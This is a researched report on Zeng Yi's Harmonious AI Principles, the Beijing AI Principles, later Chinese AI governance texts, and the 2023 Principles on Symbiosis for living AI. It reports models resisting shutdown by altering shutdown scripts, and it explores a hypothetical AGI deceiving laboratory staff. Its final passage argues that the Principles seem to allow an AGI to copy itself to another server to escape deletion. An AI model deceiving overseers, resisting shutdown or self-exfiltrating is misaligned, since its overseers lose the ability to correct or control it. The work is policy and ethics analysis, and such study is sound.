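# Zeng Yi's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles and human–AI symbiosis

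## The 2018 proposal and the idea of harmony behind it

The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles (HAIP) are a set of ethical principles for AI that Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his group published in 2018. Zeng argued for what he calls harmonious AI, in which designers consider both humans and future AI and aim for good relations between them. He calls this aim "optimizing symbiosis", meaning actively improving how humans and AI live together rather than only preventing harm. Most writers on AI ethics at the time took a human-centred view, holding that people should design and judge AI by what it does for humans.

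Zeng has kept to this idea since 2018. It reappears in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), and in his 2025 proposal for "super co-alignment", under which humans and a superintelligence would work out shared values together.

### Zeng Yi and the first AI principles

Zeng, who signs his English papers Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation and works on AI modelled on the brain. His platform BrainCog uses neural networks to simulate the brains of different animal species, and his page on the BrainCog site gives "conscious living" machines as part of the platform's long-term goal. Because he hopes to build living machines, he has an obvious reason to ask how people should treat them. He also drafts ethics texts and advises governments. Responsible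 AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and a board member of China's national governance committee for next-generation AI.

HAIP appeared while many organizations were publishing AI principles. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 sets, two from 2016, thirteen from 2017 and twelve from 2018. Thirteen came from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, ten from companies (including Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony) and only four from governments. By October 2020, Zeng had counted at least 76 sets.

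Much of this literature assumed that machines would be subordinate to humans. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) reproduces many of the texts chronologically. A British set drafted in 2010 describes robots as products and manufactured artefacts, and holds humans responsible. The Asilomar principles, from the Future of Life Institute in January 2017, call for highly autonomous systems to have goals that align with human values. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, wanted a "Human-In-Command" approach and a ban on attributing responsibility to robots. None of these drafters asked whether a machine might have interests. The Montreal Declaration came closest. Its November 2017 draft said AI should promote the well-being of "all sentient creatures", but the phrase fits animals at least as well as computers.

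### What HAIP contains and who wrote it

The HAIP text was hosted on the Institute of Automation's web server but is not readily available today, so this report cannot describe it item by item. The fullest description of its contents in English is third-hand. Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, surveyed attitudes to AI and robots in China, Japan and South Korea, and Heath (2020) condensed that chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in a summary of the same title. According to Heath, HAIP promotes harmony of humans with AI and robots through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. She gives two examples: AI should have privacy, and humans should not show bias towards machines.

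Those two examples are nearly all the available evidence that HAIP addressed AI's own standpoint. In AI ethics, privacy ordinarily means the privacy of the people whose data a system handles, and bias means the system's unfairness to people. Under HAIP, humans instead owe privacy and fair treatment to the machine. The word "mutual" is weaker evidence, because one can ask for mutual respect between people and machines while caring only about the effect on people. Heath's wording leaves unclear whether HAIP covered AI in general or only some future AI, and it gives no reason why a machine should want privacy.

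*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), from the same Montreal institute, repeats Heath's description of HAIP almost word for word, so it is not independent evidence. Heath also mentions an idea from another Chinese author, Hanniman Huang, that AI and robots are a new species that should eventually become part of human society. It is Huang's idea that Heath compares with the Chinese Buddhist thought that everything can become the Buddha.

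Sources credit HAIP slightly differently. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu cite it under the name "HAIP Initiative", without naming an individual. Heath describes it as "led by" Zeng. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list on the website of Zeng's own centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, has "Yi Zeng as the author". The list does name collaborators on other documents, such as Enmeng Lu for the Beijing AI Principles. Most likely, Zeng wrote HAIP and a group put its name to it.

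### Scoring 27 proposals

*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* is the best contemporary evidence of how Zeng's team saw HAIP among rival sets of principles. The paper appeared in December 2018, and the team took it to a workshop on safe AI the following month. They wanted to show that no single set of principles is complete and that the sets should complement one another, so they needed a way to compare documents that use different words for similar things.

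They began with ten topics: humanity, collaboration, share, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/ASI. The last pair of abbreviations stands for artificial general intelligence, which in Zeng's usage reaches the human level in all cognitive functions, and artificial superintelligence, which surpasses it. For each topic they chose keywords by hand. They then widened the lists with word2vec, a technique that represents every word as a vector, a long row of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear around it (here in a large collection of news text). Two words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity:

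cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. For each keyword, the team ranked other words by this score, read down the list to the first word that had obviously drifted from the keyword's meaning, and discarded everything ranked below it. For "fairness", this method added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". The team also added some phrases by hand.

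A document covered a topic if it contained any of the topic's words, and its topic coverage was the share of the ten topics it covered. One proposal covered all ten. HAIP covered eight, which put it joint seventh out of 27, but it ranked only sixteenth by individual keywords. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to HAIP covering its topics without much detail. SAP's principles ranked higher by keywords (tenth) than by topics (joint fourteenth), because SAP wrote at length about a few subjects and left out others.

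The method is crude, and the team acknowledge some of its limits. For example, "race" means an arms race in the Asilomar principles, which belongs under collaboration, but ethnicity in the trade unions' text, which belongs under fairness. They also warn that low coverage may reflect a different emphasis rather than neglect. Their comparison of publishers also needs care. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit bodies did, but the government group contained only four documents. The team guess that companies say little about privacy because the subject is sensitive for them, and they present this as a guess.

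The choice of topics is a problem for HAIP, because none of the ten concerns AI's own interests or harmony. The AGI/ASI topic comes closest to covering AI's interests, but its keywords are only names for advanced AI, so a warning that superintelligence may kill everyone and a plea to respect it would receive the same score. The humanity topic includes "human-centered" and "human-friendly" among its keywords, so a document gains credit for the outlook HAIP was meant to correct.

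The measure probably counts what is distinctive in HAIP as ordinary coverage, which is worse than overlooking it. "Privacy" is a keyword for the privacy topic and "bias" for the fairness topic. If HAIP used those words in the sense that Heath reports, its demand that AI should have privacy would count as coverage of privacy, alongside corporate promises about customer data. HAIP's score of eight out of ten therefore shows that its vocabulary overlapped with everyone else's, but very little about whether its content did.

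The team also had a conflict of interest, because all three members worked at the Institute of Automation, which hosted HAIP, and Zeng wrote it. They list HAIP among the academic and non-profit proposals without mentioning the connection, although the web address in their references reveals it. I don't think this matters much for the scores, since HAIP came sixteenth. It matters more for the advice at the end of the paper.

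### From human-centred to harmonious design

Zeng and colleagues close with recommendations for future AI principles. They say companies and academics should take safety more seriously, since many AI firms had not done so. Drafters should also plan for AGI and superintelligence, which most of the 27 texts did not cover. Finally, principles should move "From Human-centered to Harmonious", with a design that treats "both human and future AI as cognitive living systems". The word "Harmonious" comes from HAIP's title.

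The argument for it takes up two sentences. The team write that existing proposals concentrate on beneficial, human-centred design and leave out the fact that human society is itself "on the way for transformation". They do not say what the transformation is, but a slide that Zeng presented two years later helps explain it. The slide shows machines becoming more human and humans becoming more mechanical, with both lines ending in "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings", and includes the question "Who WE will Be?" If humans and machines are converging, "human" is an unstable basis for design. The worry is intelligible, but it rests on a forecast, and even a correct forecast would not settle how much weight the interests of the machines should get.

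The phrase "cognitive living systems" also combines properties that don't always occur together. A system that solves problems is cognitive in some sense but may not be alive, and a plant is alive but, as far as anyone knows, has no point of view that others could respect or ignore. Moral concern for AI needs some account of what can go well or badly for the AI itself, which the 2018 paper doesn't provide.

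Its quotations from other proposals show how much the drafters disagreed. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, held in its 2017 draft that autonomous systems should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control", and that for the foreseeable future they should not receive rights equal to human rights. IBM predicted that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", and therefore emphasized AI that augments human intelligence. By contrast, the ninth guideline of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence requires AI to abide by the same ethical rules as the society's human members "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society".

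Zeng's disagreement with IBM is about facts. If IBM is right that no AI will ever have a standpoint, a principle protecting such an AI would apply to nothing. His dispute with the IEEE is about authority, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that some machine was conscious, because people can accept duties towards a being and still insist on controlling it, as parents do with children. On rights, the two positions may not conflict for now, since the IEEE limited its refusal to the foreseeable future and Zeng was writing about future AI. The Japanese guideline is the closest to HAIP in the sample because it allows for machines to become part of society. Yet it places the obligations on the AI, which has to earn its place by good conduct, whereas the two HAIP items that Heath reports place them on humans.

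### Confucius, *wa* and Ubuntu

Zeng traced the origins of his idea in a 2020 talk to the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament. In his slides, titled *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he arranged visions of AI between a "Human Centric" pole and an "Ecology/Cosmos Centric" one. They included Stanford's human-centred AI, Berkeley's human-compatible AI, the European Union's trustworthy AI and his own harmonious AI.

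Zeng traced harmony to Confucius, around 500 BCE, and described it as a series of widening relations, first among self, family and governments, then among races and countries, and finally between humans and AI. The early steps follow Confucian texts, which begin with the cultivation of the self and work outwards through the family to the state. The step to AI is Zeng's own addition. In an essay published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Gal reports that Zeng justifies this step by saying that harmony in Chinese philosophy means that all life forms evolve together without competing, and that this applies especially to dealings between humans and machines. The justification works only if AI is a life form, which a sceptic would dispute.

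Zeng also draws on two sources from outside China. According to his slide, *wa*, the Japanese concept of harmony, implies a "peaceful unity and conformity" in which members of a group put the community's continuation above their personal interests. Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, holds that "I am because we are". In this philosophy, a person with Ubuntu belongs to a greater whole and so does not feel threatened by the abilities of others. Zeng sums up with the slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a saying in the Confucian *Analects* that the gentleman harmonises without conforming.

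The sources are less consistent with each other than the slides suggest. Classical Confucians distinguished harmony from sameness and compared it to music, where notes make a chord only because they stay different. Zeng, however, defines *wa* as requiring conformity. In a society of humans and AI, the Confucian version means each side may keep values that the other does not share while they adjust to each other. If conformity is required, one side has to give way, and if the AI is a superintelligence, that side may well be the humans.

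Bing Song, who edited *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection by Chinese philosophers on AI, partly supports Zeng. Song finds that the Chinese traditions do not place human beings at the centre of the world in the way that much Western thought does. *Chinese Perspectives on AI Ethics* quotes Song on values that extend to other beings, perhaps even to "conscious" machines. But Song also finds that, among Chinese thinkers, Confucian scholars are the most alarmed about AI. Their alarm is understandable, because Confucian ethics is about what people owe each other as parents and children, friends, rulers and subjects, and a machine that takes over the care of an ageing parent interferes with those ties. This is a difficulty for Zeng, who draws mainly on Confucius, although Daoist or Buddhist sources might have served him better.

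In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Daniel Bell and Pei Wang use related material to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Zeng. Bell is a political theorist who has written widely on Confucianism. They argue that some unequal relations are morally justified, including relations between humans and machines, and that humans should stand to intelligent machines as masters to slaves. Confucian harmony has always been compatible with rank, so long as each party performs its role well. A society in which humans command and AI obeys could count as harmonious in that sense, and the IEEE could endorse it. The appeal to harmony therefore cannot by itself establish that AI deserves consideration for its own sake. That conclusion needs the separate premise that future AI will be alive and have a standpoint.

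Not all Chinese philosophers are relaxed about advanced AI. Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, which Ding translated under the title *The Bostrom of China?*, likening Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher best known for warning of those risks. Harmony also has political uses that Zeng's slides leave out. Heath notes that China's national textbook on engineering ethics teaches that "the group precedes the individual, and harmony precedes conflict". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, suggests that official talk of "human-machine harmony" may be meant to prepare society for more data-driven monitoring. This suspicion concerns the government's use of the phrase and is not evidence about Zeng's motives, but readers have reason to ask who is supposed to adapt to whom when a Chinese policy text mentions harmony.

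### Tool, partner or enemy

In the same Berlin talk, Zeng distinguished three roles that people assign to AI: tools, partners, and competitors or enemies. His slide carries the note "Most Countries in Western Society", apparently attached to the role of enemy. The documents in his own 2018 sample do not fit that note well. IBM and the IEEE, both based in the United States, wrote about AI as something to use and control. Western drafters of principles mostly thought of AI as a tool, although fear of AI as a rival is present in Western fiction and in the debate about superintelligence.

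Gal, who uses a simpler spectrum from tool to partner, found that Chinese policy was also moving towards the tool end, while local practice and popular culture experimented with partnership. Heath's summary includes the example of Xian'er, a robot monk with more than a million social media followers. Japan showed a similar split, with official principles moving towards tools while the public actively sought out partner-like machines. HAIP was thus a minority position in China, at least among policymakers.

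In 2020, Zeng did not claim that existing systems could fill the partner's role, and his hopes for partnership rested on machines that nobody had yet built. He told the Council about Chinese food-delivery riders who broke traffic rules and risked their lives because a planning algorithm required ever faster deliveries and they were fined if they fell behind. He wrote that such algorithms "do not know what it means to kill people." On another slide, he wrote that we have machines that process information but none that understand. A machine that lacks understanding cannot return respect or empathy.

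## The Beijing AI Principles and Chinese government ethics, 2019 to 2026

HAIP carried the name of only one research group, but in 2019 Zeng helped write principles for much larger bodies. On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), with Zeng as lead drafter. Just over three weeks later, a national committee on which he sat issued principles for the whole country. Both documents use "harmony" in a heading, but not in the sense that Heath reports for HAIP.

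### Fifteen principles from Beijing

Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (including Zeng's own) and an industry alliance endorsed the Beijing principles on the day of their release. BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data-protection journal, dates the release to 28 May, though other sources give a slightly different date.

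Seven of the fifteen principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance. Most of their content, such as fairness, transparency, informed consent and open platforms, also appears in other lists. The principles include all ten topics on which Zeng's team had scored other people's principles five months earlier, including AGI and superintelligence.

Under the principle "For Humanity", the purpose of AI research is to "serve humanity and conform to human values", and developers should respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. According to Heath, HAIP had also included privacy for the machine. The closest phrase in the Beijing text is "the safety and security for the AI system itself", but it appears in a principle about robustness and reliability and need not imply that the system has interests of its own.

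The principle "Harmony and Cooperation" uses Zeng's own vocabulary. It says that disciplines, sectors, organizations and regions should work together to avoid a "malicious AI race", share their experience of governance and "jointly cope with the impact of AI with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". The cooperation is among people and institutions, and AI is described as something whose impact they must cope with rather than as a partner. The Beijing AI Principles don't define "Optimizing Symbiosis", and none of the other fourteen principles depends on it. A reader unfamiliar with HAIP could easily take it to mean symbiosis among governments, companies and universities.

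The "Long-term Planning" principle leaves the most room for Zeng's view. It encourages research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and "strategic designs" to keep AI "beneficial to society and nature". The intended beneficiaries therefore include more than humans. But machines are not part of nature, and readers would count them as part of "society" only if they already thought that future AI will belong to it.

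The Beijing principles may leave out AI's own interests because a lead drafter who needs universities and companies to sign will omit claims they would dispute. A less likely explanation is that the principles mostly concern existing AI, to which Zeng never attributed interests. That doesn't explain "Long-term Planning" as well, since it was written with superintelligence in mind and still covers only its risks and benefits to others.

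### "Human-machine harmony" in Chinese and English

The office in charge of China's AI development plan set up the National New Generation AI Governance Committee. Drafting national principles was a priority for the committee that year, and it collected suggestions online and consulted experts before publishing eight principles on 17 June 2019. The byline of *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) confirms that Zeng was a member, but his membership does not show which phrases he wrote.

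The first principle in the National Governance Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) is headed 和谐友好, "harmony and friendliness". In the Chinese text, AI development should promote 人机和谐, literally "human-machine harmony". The government's document therefore places harmony between humans and machines, unlike the one Zeng led. According to the surrounding clauses, AI should aim at the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and ethics, and serve the progress of human civilization. This kind of harmony requires AI and its developers to adapt, but gives people no obligations to AI.

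English translations of the principle's heading differ slightly. *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, has the literal "Harmony and friendliness". An English version from China has "Harmony and Human-friendly". The Chinese heading leaves open who should be friendly to whom, while the second translation specifies friendliness towards humans. This is a loose translation of the four characters, but it fits the rest of the principle well.

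The Chinese text ends with a call for AI always to develop in a direction 有利于人类, "beneficial to humans". DigiChina's translation is generally the more literal of the two English versions, but here it is the looser one, with "beneficial to society". That phrase sounds closer to Zeng's broader outlook than the original does. Both versions also translate 人类权益, the "rights and interests of human beings", as "human rights", for which Chinese has a separate term.

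| | HAIP (2018), on Heath's account | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | National Governance Principles (June 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does AI serve? | Humans and AI owe each other respect, empathy and altruism | Humanity, society and nature | Humanity, with some attention to the environment |
| Does AI have interests? | Apparently, in privacy and in freedom from human bias | No mention of any | No mention of any |
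| Who controls AI? | No answer in Heath's summary | People, who should keep improving its "controllability" | People, who should be able to audit, supervise and trace it |
| What does harmony mean? | Good relations between humans and machines, with duties on the human side too | Cooperation among disciplines, institutions and regions | Machines that fit human values and serve human progress |

### From controllability to human leadership

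In September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI. The Science Ministry's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) lists their six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Another eighteen requirements apply to people and organizations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. The committee still wanted AI to "promote human–computer harmony and friendliness", as Di Toro (2026) points out in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*. But while controllability had a heading in both 2019 and 2021, harmony lost its heading and moved into the details of the requirement on human well-being, which also says that AI must be "people-centered".

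By 2023, China's main diplomatic text on AI no longer included human-machine harmony. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议) calls for "people-centred" (以人为本) development and for AI that is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). It also calls for "mutual respect", the phrase Heath uses for HAIP, but between countries, regardless of size or social system. Much of the rest is about sovereignty and every state's right to develop AI.

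The guideline that the Chinese press reported in May 2026, *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (TC260-005), goes further on control. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued it and also published an official interpretation. SESEC, a European-funded standards project in China, published an English version, *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). It lists nine principles, including a "People-Centered Approach" and "Control Remains with Humans", and none of the headings mentions harmony.

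Jiang and Shi (2026), in *Guideline calls for human-centric AI*, report that the drafters included Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek. They quote the requirement that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans", with people able to intervene at key stages. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan put it more strongly when summarizing the guideline for them, saying that human leadership must not be weakened. This is a fair summary, since the April draft had listed the weakening of human control among five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026).

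Chinese officials still discuss how people and machines should live together. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked the World AI Conference in Shanghai, "How to get along with thinking machines?" A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* reads the speech as a vision of humans collaborating with machine intelligence, provided the technology stays firmly under human control. The same contributor warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and cybersecurity. The phrase "people-centred" is similarly open to interpretation. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) finds that the May guideline ranks national interest and social order above individual well-being.

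On 30 November 2026, the AI subcommittee of China's national science ethics commission released a guideline on research into intelligent robots that shows how far policy has moved from anything like HAIP's mutual empathy. Liu (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, reports that robots must carry clear identification and that developers may not disguise them as human. Developers who work on emotional interaction, or on robots for children and elderly people, must assess whether users will become attached and find it hard to leave. They must also give users a way to end the relationship and may not optimize for stronger attachment. The subcommittee sees a person's feelings for a machine largely as a hazard. This concern is reasonable with today's products, since a company can profit from a lonely customer's affection whether or not the robot has any interests.

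### What binds anyone

Nearly all of these documents are guidance, and failing to promote human-machine harmony is not in itself illegal. BAAI offered the Beijing principles as an initiative, and the national committee described its 2019 text as a framework and guide to action. The 2021 Norms provide "ethical guidance" (伦理指引), and the 2023 Initiative is a proposal to other states. TC260 calls its May 2026 guideline a reference document, and SESEC notes that it creates no new rules. Gu (2026) reports in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引 确保人类拥有必要干预和最终控制能力* that the robot guideline is also for researchers' reference.

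SESEC still expects companies to adopt the May guideline, partly to reduce their compliance risks, and the laws on personal information and intellectual property apply in any case. Some of the vocabulary also appears in rules with more force. In April 2026 ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review. The draft, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other developers to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. The committees would confirm that a technology did not endanger human lives or undermine the social order that the Communist Party leads.

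According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers under the final version should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness. These are three of the six requirements from the 2021 Norms, almost word for word. Principles that began as advice can therefore become questions a review committee has to answer. Controllability is now one of those questions, but harmony is not among the priorities Xinhua lists.

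### Is "harmony" a distinct idea?

Di Toro considers the passages on human–computer harmony among the most original in the Chinese documents. She relies on the philosopher Li Chenyang, who describes Confucian harmony as a process that reconciles differences through "creativity and mutual transformation". Li contrasts this with the "harmony by conformity" that he finds in Pythagoras and Plato. Another philosopher, Liu JeeLoo, argues that the Confucian idea would let AI systems and robots keep the kind of ethical diversity that exists among humans.

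These are real philosophical positions, and they differ from a demand that machines obey, but the official texts don't reflect them. The first national principle requires AI to conform to human values and doesn't call for people to change in response. By Li's own standard, that is harmony by conformity. Developers would have had the same duties if the committee had deleted the four characters for human-machine harmony.

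Di Toro also contrasts how the two sides treat human status. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", while China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics is people-centred but does not mention primacy. The difference was notable in 2022, but it rests on an omission that later Chinese drafters have largely addressed. TC260 now assigns leadership to humans, and according to Gu's report on the robot guideline, researchers should uphold people's dignity and their position as subjects (主体地位).

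The case for calling harmony a political slogan starts with its history. Di Toro herself notes that President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and that the word is less common, though still important, under Xi. The MERICS analysts' suspicion about monitoring also supports this case. More recently, in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), the editors of *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Party theory journal, hope to promote 人机和谐共生, "harmonious human-machine symbiosis", which is nearly Zeng's phrase. In the same sentence they call for holding fast to the human position as subject. If both Zeng and editors who want to keep machines subordinate can use the phrase, it does little to distinguish their views.

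A third reading is that China's principles are the common international list in local wording, and Zeng has supplied the best evidence for it. In his 2022 article he wrote that the values in the position paper "follow international consensus", including human rights, fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. He called them consistent with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He had reason to stress agreement because he was presenting a government paper to foreign readers, but the texts support his claim. Apart from the references to harmony and the common destiny of humanity, most of the eight national principles would fit among the 27 sets of principles he compared in 2018.

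The third reading fits the official documents best. Harmony is a distinct idea in Li's philosophy and in Zeng's own proposals, where it affects what people should do. It may have become less prominent in the official texts after 2019 because political fashion changed or because worry about more capable AI grew, but the documents aren't enough to determine which.

### Where Zeng and official policy part

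There is little disagreement about present-day AI. In the 2022 article, Zeng wrote that "AI should remain under meaningful human control" and described it as "an electricity-like technology that empowers all", which implies that it has no wants of its own. Both statements are compatible with his hopes for future AI, but someone who read only this article would not guess that he held them.

Officials also share some of Zeng's worry about advanced systems. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control. Zeng called for a slowdown the same year. TC260 lists among the defects of current models reports that some refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. TC260 treats this behavior as a malfunction to prevent. Zeng could agree about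 today's models, but if a future AI were alive, shutting it down would also raise a moral question.

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University who contributed to the *Red Flag Manuscripts* discussion, differs most sharply from Zeng. Yang denies that AI is "digital life" (数字生命) and calls it a new tool of production, without consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own. Zeng would accept most of this as a description of existing systems. But Yang also makes a claim about what researchers should build, saying that the AI people really want is not another "mind" independent of humans. Zeng's group has a long-term goal of building conscious living machines.

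Yang's essay is not government policy, but it fits the official texts better than Zeng's hopes do. The 2023 Initiative and the 2026 Framework both call for AI to "always" (始终) be under human control, and the Initiative gives no conditions for reconsidering this. If Zeng is right about what future AI will be, this position would commit China to permanently controlling living beings with interests of their own.

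## The 2023 Principles on Symbiosis: duties of AI and duties of humans

In January 2023, Zeng set out how people and living AI should treat each other. He wrote the Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which he directs. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance hosts the full text, and the journal *AI and Ethics* later published it. The Principles are the fullest statement of the view that HAIP sketched in 2018.

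### Nine forms of life

Zeng, Lu and Sun imagine a future "sustainable symbiotic society" with at least nine major forms of life. Humans, other animals and plants already exist. Augmented humans would extend their abilities with technology such as brain-computer interfaces, and digital humans would be copies of people, made by simulating or uploading their minds. AGI and superintelligence would be living machines modelled on human intelligence. The other two are artificial plants and artificial animals, such as robot pets that are truly alive.

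The Principles on Symbiosis group humans, augmented humans, digital humans, AGI and superintelligence into a "human-based" core, and most of the principles concern relations within it. Present-day AI is not part of the core or one of the nine living members. The Principles call it machine intelligence, define it as an inanimate computing system, and say it should serve the living members.

An AI that doesn't count as living gets no protection, yet the Principles on Symbiosis never explain what makes something alive. For AGI, the test seems to be ability. An AI that matches humans in every cognitive function is alive, so one that outdoes every mathematician but lacks some ordinary social skill is not. But ability can't be what makes an artificial plant alive. The test could instead be consciousness, since the shared principles mention "sentient AI" at one point, but that would probably exclude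 plants too.

Some minds would also be hard to classify as human or AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary brain emulation called Emma, which a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. A copy of one person would be a digital human, whom Zeng, Lu and Sun regard as "essentially human". Because Emma isn't a copy of any one person, she might count as an AGI, with weaker rights, even if she and the digital human ran on the same hardware and felt the same things.

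Zeng's institutes take a conventional position on current technology. They led the drafting of *Ethical Principles and Guidelines for Digital Technology [Draft for Comments]* (2023), published nine months later. It describes today's digital services as tools and requires meaningful human control "at all times and under any circumstances". The two texts are consistent if the later one covers only machine intelligence, but its wording makes no exception for AGI.

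### The 22 principles and their conditions

| Who must follow them | Principles |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence (11) | Nature-inspired humanization; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; enabling human transformation; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection |
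| Humans (6) | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
| Both (5) | Respecting each other's values, rights and autonomy; respecting different kinds and levels of intelligence; cooperating and reconciling conflicts; building trust; working towards a lasting symbiosis |

The first four principles for AGI and superintelligence are in effect instructions to engineers to build conscious, emotional and altruistic machines modelled on nature. The other seven are closer to rules of conduct, and some resemble Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Zeng, Guan and colleagues discuss Asimov's laws as a forerunner in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm. The safety principle has the same rule, except where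 following it would endanger human society. The existence protection principle is similar to Asimov's Third Law, on self-preservation. No principle corresponds to his Second Law, that robots must obey human orders. AGI must instead comply with laws and other "constraint mechanisms".

Two principles protect AI's existence. Under the first, AGI and superintelligence should preserve themselves as long as they don't endanger the existence of humans or other intelligent beings, and they lose this protection if they break the law and a legal decision goes against them. Under the second, humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for humanity's own benefit, unless these groups pose an "extreme existential risk". The second principle covers AGI and superintelligence as groups, much as conservation law protects a species. An individual AGI therefore relies mainly on the first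 principle, which is addressed to the AGI rather than to the people who can switch it off.

The principles give humans and AGI unequal privacy. AGI may not use or share people's private information without their explicit informed consent. People must respect AGI's privacy, but only while it poses no "actual challenge to human safety", and AGI must explain itself where its private affairs concern humans.

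The empathy principle for humans has no conditions. Under it, people should not do to other types of life what they don't want other types of life to do to them. Confucius also phrased the golden rule as a prohibition. The drafters can't mean the principle literally, because it would forbid eating vegetables, and elsewhere they allow "humane and sustainable exploitation" of animals and plants. The principle also has people judge what an AI would mind by what they would mind themselves. An AI might not mind being switched off for a night or having its memory copied, and it might hate something that no human has ever thought of.

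Under the Principles, humans should respect the dignity, autonomy and other rights of AGI and superintelligence "on the premise of not harming humans". AGI's duty to respect human autonomy does not depend on humans not harming AI.

The Principles also give AGI and superintelligence a share in making the future society's principles, norms and laws, this time unconditionally. That share could be anything from an advisory role to a veto. Majority voting would be difficult if one party can copy itself, and the Principles propose no procedure. They only advise all sides to reconcile conflicting interests through empathy and altruism.

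### A laboratory and its AGI

Suppose a laboratory suspects that its AGI is deceiving the staff. It wants to read the AGI's private records and then switch it off.

A suspicion is not an actual challenge to human safety, so the AGI's privacy still seems to hold, even though the records may be the only way to find out whether the suspicion is true. The AGI has to explain itself, but its explanations are weak evidence when it is suspected of lying. The laboratory's best argument is creators' responsibility, which requires people to check and verify the intelligent beings they help build. They would struggle to do this without access to evidence, so the laboratory is probably allowed to read the records, or at least those relevant to the suspicion. This is an inference, because the drafters did not rank the two principles.

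*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers' control schemes often use one model to check another. But the privacy rule for AGI also applies between AIs. An AGI should not use another's private information without its consent, and the drafters give no exception for safety. On a strict reading, the staff may open the records themselves but may not ask a second AGI to help. They could use a lifeless monitor, though it might not be capable enough to catch the AGI.

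Switching the AGI off is harder to justify. The exception to existence protection requires both a breach of legal constraints and a legal decision, so the laboratory cannot permanently delete the AGI on its own authority, and deceiving the staff may not be illegal. A pause that preserves the AGI's memory is easier to defend, since staff can reverse it and the AGI arguably still exists. The Principles do not distinguish a pause from a deletion. Butlin and Lappas (2025) list the moral significance of a temporary shutdown among the open questions about conscious AI in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*.

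It isn't clear that the AGI has to cooperate, either. If it copied itself to another server to escape deletion, the copying alone would endanger nobody's existence, so the principle of existence protection seems to allow it. The clearest objection would be based on the principle on constraint mechanisms, which applies only if a law already prohibits such copying.

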